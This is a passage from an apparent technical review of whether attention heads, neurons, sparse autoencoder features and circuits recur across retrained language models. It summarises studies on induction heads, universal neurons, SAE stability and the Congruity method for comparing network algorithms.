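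The correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The onset is better evidence. A curve fitted to all 36 models puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step run. Trott also points out that the study measured only where heads attend, so it does not establish that the models' predictions depend on those heads.

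### Induction heads

Trott considers induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, particularly promising candidates for a mechanism that recurs across models. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training. They also depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the connection between the two kinds of head recurs too. Trott suggests that induction heads are common because training rewards next-token prediction, which copying repeated sequences directly improves.

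Barez and colleagues report that Olsson and others (2022) saw induction heads form within a narrow period of training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of the text. Seeds seem to have little effect on when the heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports results for models trained with three seeds at each of six combinations of batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). The point of emergence varied little between seeds, and a formula based on batch size and context length predicted it well for all three.

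More complex heads may form much later. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, while function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates, appeared at around step 16,000. The models differ in size, so this is evidence about scale and doesn't show whether function-vector heads form at about the same step across seeds.

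The recurrence of induction heads is the best available evidence that retrained language models share mechanisms, but "induction head" is a fairly loose category. The standard explanation of induction heads left out much of what they did in Redwood Research's two-layer model, so two models can both have heads that pass the usual test for induction and still differ in what else those heads do.

### Matching every head

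Bali and colleagues compared all the heads in their models, including those whose function was unknown. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, for a total of 1,210 training runs. Twenty-four configurations covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and two optimisers (the rules for updating the weights), with 50 seeds for each configuration. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, using five seeds each.

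Their measure of a head's stability uses its attention pattern, a grid that records how much each token in a prompt attends to itself and to each earlier token. The rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every model, so the patterns are directly comparable even though head numbers are arbitrary. For head *i* in one model:

1. Run that model and a retrained one on the same prompt. Compute the cosine similarity between head *i*'s pattern and the pattern of each head *j* in the same layer of the retrained model. The result is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never overlap.
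2. Average over 100 prompts to get *s*(*i*, *j*).
3. Keep the highest value, which belongs to the best-matching head.
4. Repeat for all the other retrained models and average the results.

With *N* training runs, the stability of head *i* is therefore

*S*(*i*) = [sum over the other runs of max over *j* of *s*(*i*, *j*)] ÷ (*N* − 1).

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability (a similarity score, not the share of heads that recur) was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were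 more spread out over neighbouring layers.

Part of this dip may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that those in the early and late layers resembled one another, while those in the middle layers were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a good match in any retrained model. Several heads may also share a best match, since the procedure does not match heads one to one. The stability score does not correct for either effect, so we can't tell how much of the dip is due to the seed and how much to the greater variety of heads in the middle layers.

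When the researchers cut the same 20 texts into prompts of 5 to 50 words, stability was much lower for the longer prompts, especially in the middle layers. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. Some of the drop could also arise because unrelated heads score as more similar on short prompts. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree only on the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the second, whose previous token is the first. With *n* tokens, their similarity is 2/*n*, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

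### Weight decay and important heads

Stability also depends on the optimiser. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore compared Adam, their standard optimiser, with AdamW, which uses weight decay to keep weights smaller. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but only slightly in shallow models with MLP blocks. Predictive performance hardly changed in most cases.

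Two training recipes can produce equally good models whose attention heads recur across seeds to very different degrees. The figure of 0.70 comes from models trained without weight decay, a common technique, so it probably understates the stability of similar models trained with weight decay.

The researchers also tested whether the unstable heads matter by setting one head's output to zero at a time, in one model from each configuration, and measuring how much the model's predictions got worse. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in their layer. If this holds up, a circuit from a single model may rely most on the heads that are hardest to find again in retrained models. But the correlations were small and noisy, each was calculated from only the 8 to 16 heads in a layer, and backup heads may have hidden some of the effects.

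The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, consistently scored as more similar across seeds than the heads did. This could happen if different sets of heads add up to similar information. However, the researchers used a different measure for the residual stream, one that ignores rotations of the space, so the higher score alone does not show that the stream is more stable.

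### What a head writes

An attention head uses one set of weights to select which positions to read from and another to determine what to write from them. Attention patterns capture only the selection. In the IOI circuit, for example, name movers raise the score of the name they attend to and negative name movers lower it. If one training run produced a name mover and another produced a negative name mover with the same attention pattern, Bali and colleagues' measure would count them as a perfect match. The measure can also miss similarities, since heads that attend to different tokens may write the same information.

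Inactive heads are another complication. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that heads often put all their attention on the marker at the start of a text, and suggest that this switches them off. In one version of GPT-2 medium, the median head's output from that position was about 19 times smaller than its output from other positions. Two heads that are off for most of the test prompts will have nearly the same attention pattern, even if they do different things when they are on.

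Even the attention pattern can mislead if the test sentences are too alike. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two heads in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model that attend to a word that disambiguates a noun, such as "friendly" before "lamb". When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly" and the other switched to "of". The second head had mostly been attending to whatever came just before the noun.

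Disabling the attention of these heads reduced the model's ability to separate the noun's meanings more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. One head mattered more early in training and the other later. The effect was about 30 times smaller for the best candidates in the 410-million-parameter model, perhaps because it has 16 times as many heads and their functions overlap. Other seeds of the smallest model showed different patterns of specialisation.

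### Neurons that recur

The work by Gurnee and colleagues was an early attempt to measure universality in language models one neuron at a time. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. The *excess correlation* of neuron *i* is the average, over the other four models, of

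(best correlation with a real neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture).

If the best real match is 0.8 and the best mixture reaches 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Without the subtraction, a neuron could score well just because a layer of the other model contains similar information. The excess is high only if individual neurons in the two models match.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, a difference the researchers could not explain. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some fire for one word, for a token that follows a comma, or for places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responds to the letter and, less strongly,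 to words that start with it.

The threshold of 0.5 is a convention. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on GPT-2 small at different stages of training:

| Threshold | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first of these checkpoints. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and this share was lowest in the middle layers.

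Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than removing all the others. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small barely needs about 95% of its neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same architecture failed at IOI when they removed every MLP block except the first. Nandan and colleagues call the other neurons "controls" and do not give the size of this group. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the result may mostly concern that layer.

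Models with a low share of matching neurons may still learn the same features, since each model could represent a feature with a different mixture of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. They also found a pattern that doesn't depend on matching neurons. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of words, such as years, become more common past the halfway point of the network, and neurons that lower such probabilities become much more common in the last few layers.

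### Heads that change jobs during training

Attention heads can change function within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which continued series such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed roughly level.

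The researchers then checked whether the IOI algorithm had persisted through these changes. They identified the circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. At each checkpoint, they looked for heads that passed the test for each role and measured how much those heads contributed. For example, they compared the effect of cutting the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers with the effect of cutting the signals from all earlier heads. The contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly set the names' scores. These contributions did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

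This is good evidence that some head filled each role throughout training, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because the percentages do not rule out other routes, which may have changed. The circuits also differed somewhat between model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, but larger ones did. The Pythia counterparts of GPT-2's negative name movers helped the model by lowering the score of the wrong name.

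Tigges and colleagues studied only one training run at each model size, so their results don't show that different seeds lead to the same algorithm. But the results do affect how we should word an explanation. If the name-mover role can shift from one head to another within a run, a list of heads may describe only one checkpoint, while a description of roles can hold for most of the run.

A structure can also develop differently from one seed to another. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the tokens that a small language model processes, based on how the model's components respond to them. The map had the same overall shape in four seeds. In two of the seeds, but not the other two, a group of tokens split off from the main body as a cluster of spacing tokens developed. The paper examines only the first seed closely and reports that the reason for the difference is unknown.

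### Larger models and the shortage of seeds

The comparisons of heads and neurons across seeds described here stop at 410 million parameters. For larger models, the evidence mostly concerns outputs. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differed only in starting weights, data order or the subset of data. The variants predicted different probabilities for the next token but became more similar as training went on. In the smaller Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to a final level of 0.5. The two studies used different measures, so their results may not conflict.

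Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly disagreement between seeds shrinks as models grow. They averaged the log probabilities that several models gave to each possible next token, then calculated how much lower the loss of this combined prediction was than the models' average loss. The difference is zero if the models always agree. In the three public families with independent seeds (Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi), this difference shrank in proportion to *N*^(−*γ*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *γ* was between about 0.14 and 0.20. A model ten times larger had only 27% to 37% less disagreement. The avoidable error common to all seeds shrank faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total avoidable error. At these rates, scale alone would make retrained models interchangeable only slowly,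 though disagreement about the next token does not show whether their circuits differ.

Few families have more than one public training run per size, mainly because of the cost. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, gives an estimate of about $10 million in computing costs for 25 seeds, and its researchers decided to train each model once. Van der Wal and colleagues later added the other seeds but could not afford to go beyond 410 million parameters. They also list earlier sets:

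| Models | Seeds | Public |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, which fills in missing words | 25 | Yes |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 5 of each | Yes |
| Pythia, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 at each of five sizes | Yes |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 10 | No |

Bali and colleagues have since released the weights of all their models, the largest of which has 124 million parameters.

With so few runs, a single faulty one can affect the results. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one of the five GPT-2 medium models because of a known problem. Gurnee and colleagues had used all five, but a neuron's best match was usually about equally strong in each model, so the faulty run probably had little effect on their count. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters.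 In both, the loss jumped suddenly during training, and the final accuracy was unusual for a model of that size.

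## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Retrained copies of GPT-2 have few matching neurons but could still share features. To test this, researchers usually extract the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training also depends on a random seed. Some experiments keep the language model fixed and retrain only the SAE, while others train an SAE on each of several separately trained models.

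### Training an SAE and matching its latents

An SAE takes the activations *h* from one place in a model and rewrites them in two steps:

*z* = *σ*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

In GPT-2 small, *h* is a list of 768 numbers from the residual stream. The list *z* often has 16,384 numbers or more, but *σ* sets nearly all of them to zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one latent. A latent's encoder vector (a row of *W*_enc) determines when it fires, and its decoder vector (a column of *W*_dec) is the direction it adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*.

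Training reduces

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α* × (sparsity penalty),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. In older designs, *σ* is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero. Either way, the SAE has to describe each activation with a few latents, and researchers hope that those latents will correspond to features. The reconstruction is never perfect.

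Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing up their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their vectors. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, or an angle of about 46°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never meet this threshold, because they are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents and both similarities were above 0.7. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, where they work, this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two pairings disagree. A looser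 method matches each latent to its nearest counterpart, even if several latents share the same one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of measure, since a high score on the looser one does not guarantee a high score on the stricter one.

### Retraining the SAE on one model

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP block of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. (The blog post gives 53% for SAEs it describes the same way.) Their largest SAEs, with 131,000 latents and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

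The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of seeds increased. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, an average of 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs the researchers trained.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the texts on which each latent fired, then tested whether it could use the description to predict where the latent would fire. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the model predicted its firing correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on something unrelated. A researcher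 who trained only the other SAE might miss the citation feature.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the differences between SAEs to the training loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. This explains how SAEs can differ, but not why some features recur in every SAE while others appear in only one.

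### How often each feature comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence separately for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, and only the starting weights differed. The researchers took one SAE as a reference and gave each of its latents a *reappearance probability*:

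*p̂* = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at a cosine of 0.7 or more) ÷ 95.

A latent with a counterpart in 76 of the other SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The mean probability was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called latents stable if the probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of latents in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable.

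The mean is also the average share of latents with a counterpart in another SAE, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, though the two experiments used different models and dictionary sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, which makes a match easier. Allowing several latents to share a counterpart made almost no difference to their result.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. One fired on words that start with "Tor", whereas a typical stable latent fired on the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

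To find out how much each group matters, the researchers set some of its latents to zero, put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often. Removing unstable latents still did little damage to the reconstruction or the predictions, while removing stable ones did much more.

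The result is reassuring for anyone who uses a single SAE to describe a model's ordinary behaviour, because the features that would disappear on retraining have little individual effect. But the test averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on only a few tokens in ten thousand can have a large effect on those tokens and still barely change the average.

### Several bases for one plane

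Two SAEs can describe the same region of activation space without having a single latent in common. Suppose part of a model's activations lies in a plane. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in it. One SAE learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct any activation in the plane exactly:

| Activation (length 1) | First SAE | Second SAE |
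|---|---|---|
| At 0° | 1 × (0°) | 1 × (60°) + 1 × (300°) |
| At 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
| At 60° | 1 × (0°) + 1 × (120°) | 1 × (60°) |

If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of directions has an advantage, and the starting weights determine which one an SAE learns. The nearest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 finds no shared features. This is a failure of identifiability, like the alternative circuits in the XOR network.

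Now suppose the activations occur only at 0°, 120° and 240°. The first SAE needs one latent to reconstruct each activation, while the second needs two, so training for sparsity favours the first. SAEs can recover a feature reliably when the activations single out its direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors fills) of 59% to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as those of the first. This suggests that the unstable latents spanned a similar subspace in each SAE, even though the individual latents did not recur.

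This subspace has around 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than a plane. That leaves many more ways to choose a set of directions, so two choices are much less likely to match. The finding is also less specific, because a subspace that fills most of the activation space rules out little about where the features are.

The researchers then tested the mechanism on artificial data. They defined 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The plane alone can't explain such a low figure, because if 20 latents were spread around a plane, nearly all would have a counterpart within 46° in another SAE. The learned latents probably also pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov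 and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises from this kind of ambiguity.

They also pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction and are not simply noise.

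### Dictionary size, sparsity and data

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a reason why agreement might depend on dictionary size. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding a few members of a fixed set of "atomic" features. Under further conditions, they prove that a good dictionary too small for the whole set still recovers the most common features. The guarantee covers any feature whose frequency is at least a certain multiple of the combined frequency of the features that don't fit.

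On this account, small dictionaries should contain mostly common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same data. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, and more common features were more likely to have them. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. Dictionaries of 16,384 trained on different selections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. These tests changed the size or the data, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. The SAEs were also trained on the outputs of text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may not carry over to the residual stream.

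When only the seed changed, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs on the Pythia model shared a smaller fraction of their features as the dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern in the share of unstable latents:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
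| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The number of active latents has a more consistent effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80 in GPT-2, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper change: about 64% of features were stable at 64 active latents, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. The paper also predicts which features are stable without retraining, using six statistics from a single SAE, including how crowded a latent is by its neighbours. These predictions ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

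The share of features that recur also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 with ReLU SAEs, which were also smaller than Paulo and Belrose's. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU SAE had 81% stable latents and only 0.3% unstable ones, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. A researcher can therefore get more reproducible features by accepting a worse reconstruction, and a figure for how many features recur means little without the SAE's design and settings.

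More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

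Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the amount of data grows, provided that training reaches the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. An evenly filled plane violates the uniqueness condition, because many sets of directions are equally good however much data is used. This fits the results for GPT-2, where the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

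### Plausible labels from a random network

A convincing label does not show that a feature will recur, or even that the model has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. For many latents, automatically generated descriptions still predicted well when the latent would fire, as Heap and others had found with random transformers in 2025. One likely reason is that a random network still produces different activations for different words, so a latent can respond consistently to a particular word or part of a word.

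Recurrence across SAEs distinguished the two networks much better. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large group of stable latents, while for those trained on the random one this group shrank sharply, leaving most latents unstable. A good label is evidence that a latent responds to something people recognise in the text, whereas recurrence is evidence that the activations favour a particular direction. Showing that the model uses that direction requires an intervention.

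### SAEs from separately trained models

When the language model is retrained as well, even identical features may point in different directions, because nothing fixes the axes of the residual stream. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on a two-layer, 104,000-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets, and on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

McCann trained a separate SAE on each model's activations at the same layer and compared only the SAEs' decoder vectors, without first aligning the models. A latent counted as matched if its cosine similarity with a latent in the other SAE was above 0.5, a lower threshold than the usual 0.7. By this measure, about 98% of latents matched.

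McCann then used the SAE from one model to reconstruct the activations of another. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. At most layers, the score was below zero. McCann next ran both models on the same text and fitted the rotation that brought one set of activations as close as possible to the other. With the activations rotated, the original SAE worked again:

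| Measure | Bracket model | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | below 0 at every internal layer | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's firing in the two models, without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| The same correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal – but only up to an unknown random rotation*, McCann claims that the fitted rotations for Pythia were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and invites particular scrutiny of this claim.

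The 98% figure is hard to explain if the rotations are random. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves almost no similarity between a direction and its rotated copy, and even the best match among several thousand random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. But the average best match in Pythia was above 0.9 at the middle layers. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoder vectors moved little during training. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study, which matched features between layers using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. They learned from the DeepMind team that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed. If McCann's SAEs also shared a seed, the 98% may reflect their common starting point, in which case it isn't evidence of shared features.

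A high reconstruction score after rotation could mean only that the two sets of activations have a similar overall shape. On the bracket model, an SAE could reconstruct even random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, if the noise had the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real activations. The firing correlations are a better test of individual features. After rotation, between 15% and 51% of Pythia latents, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5, compared with at most 8% before. So rotation accounts for part of the difference between the models, but many latents still respond differently. McCann tested no model larger than 70 million parameters and leaves models above 10 billion as an open question.

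*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes more flexible maps between models of different sizes in the same family. Each map is a learned linear transformation plus a shift. Starting a large model's SAE from a translated copy of a small model's SAE saved about half of the training computation, so the small model's features must have been at least a useful approximation of the large model's.

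Researchers can also avoid the problem of rotation by pairing latents that fire on the same texts, whatever their directions. Peng and colleagues did this for embedding models from two different developers, with 131,000 latents each. About 11,000 pairs had a correlation above 0.7, and 27,000 above 0.5. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired latents from different language models in the same way, then compared how the paired features were arranged in each model, using measures that ignore rotation, and found high similarity. This is evidence about how matched features relate to one another, but it doesn't show how many features have no match.

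In GPT-2, a feature found by one SAE reappears in another SAE trained on the same model with a mean probability of about 0.75. This is the baseline for comparing SAEs from separately trained copies of GPT-2. If those SAEs also reached 0.75 after alignment, under the same matching rule, the SAE's seed could explain all of the disagreement.

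## Tests of whether two networks compute in the same way

Researchers who compare networks by pairing their heads, neurons or SAE latents have to decide what counts as a match, and the result often depends on that decision. Two methods published in 2026 compare mechanisms without pairing parts or fully describing either network. One scores how similar two networks' algorithms are. The other establishes, with a known risk of error, that a network's mechanism has a particular property, such as having a circuit of at most two heads.

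### Equivalence through implementations

Méloux and colleagues found that one network can have many valid explanations, so two researchers could explain identical networks differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore compare explanations by which networks they fit. In their terms, an *interpretation* is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and its *implementations* are the networks it correctly explains. Two interpretations are *equivalent* if they have the same implementations.

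Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm. But altering a part of a network that doesn't affect the behaviour should leave the explanation unchanged, so each such alteration gives another implementation. Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, uses this to compare networks 1 and 2:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit.
2. Run all four variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
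3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map from one set of activations predicts the other. Do this in both directions and keep the larger error.
4. Check whether a variant of network 1 is closer to its sibling than to a variant of network 2. Then do the same starting from network 2.
5. Repeat many times, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of rounds in which the sibling was closer.

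The score is

congruity = 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|.

If the activations contain no information about which network a variant came from, the sibling is closer half the time, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is 1. If siblings are always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.3. A linear map can undo a reordering of units or a rotation of the space, so those differences don't lower the score.

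The formula can give a perfect score of 1 to two clearly different sets of variants, because the score is also 1 when *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0. This could happen if the variants of network 1 form a tight cluster in the middle of widely scattered variants of network 2. Siblings from the cluster are then always closest to each other, while each scattered variant is closer to the cluster than to its own sibling.

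### Six algorithms and two model families

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they built a transformer by hand, then generated 100 more with the same algorithm but different weights and two to six layers. All 600 generated transformers were at least 96% accurate.

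Congruity scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network. Congruity therefore distinguished the algorithms, with intermediate scores for those that shared a step.

The next test used indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models use a different one that is consistent across sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. Over 200 sentences, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between families.

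This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but the two families also differ in architecture and training data, and Congruity may reflect those differences as well as the algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families had unusually high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. No two of the language models they compared differed only in seed. The variants in the first test were separate networks, while here they were copies of one model with some heads altered, so success in the first test does not show that this way of making variants works.

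Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would be enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one on this task. That holds only for a fairly coarse interpretation, since larger Pythia models use duplicate token heads and the smaller model does not.

The score also has no fixed scale. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its naming of parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all kinds of next word, which is higher than the 0.43 between different sorting algorithms. As they had expected, it was higher still for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, because these depend mostly on grammar.

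### What Congruity takes for granted

Researchers can test for congruity without describing the algorithm, but they have to know which parts of each network are unimportant. Sun and Toneva point out that identifying these parts is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers can test the parts one at a time. However, testing parts one at a time can miss backup heads. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits.

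Researchers also have to choose a level of abstraction, and in Congruity they do so by deciding which alterations are harmless. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition are the same if it only matters that the network adds angles, but different if it also matters whether the network multiplies or averages.

It might seem better to avoid this choice and call two networks equivalent if they match at *some* level. Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks with the same outputs on a task would then be equivalent. They give three constructions:

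- The description "take the input, return the answer" fits both networks.
- A third network can run the two side by side and average their answers. It gives the same answers, and each original network is a valid simplified description of it, because we can ignore the other half.
- If each network has at least one unused part, a relabelling can pack all the working values of one network into the unused part of the other. This resembles the flexible maps that match any algorithm to any network.

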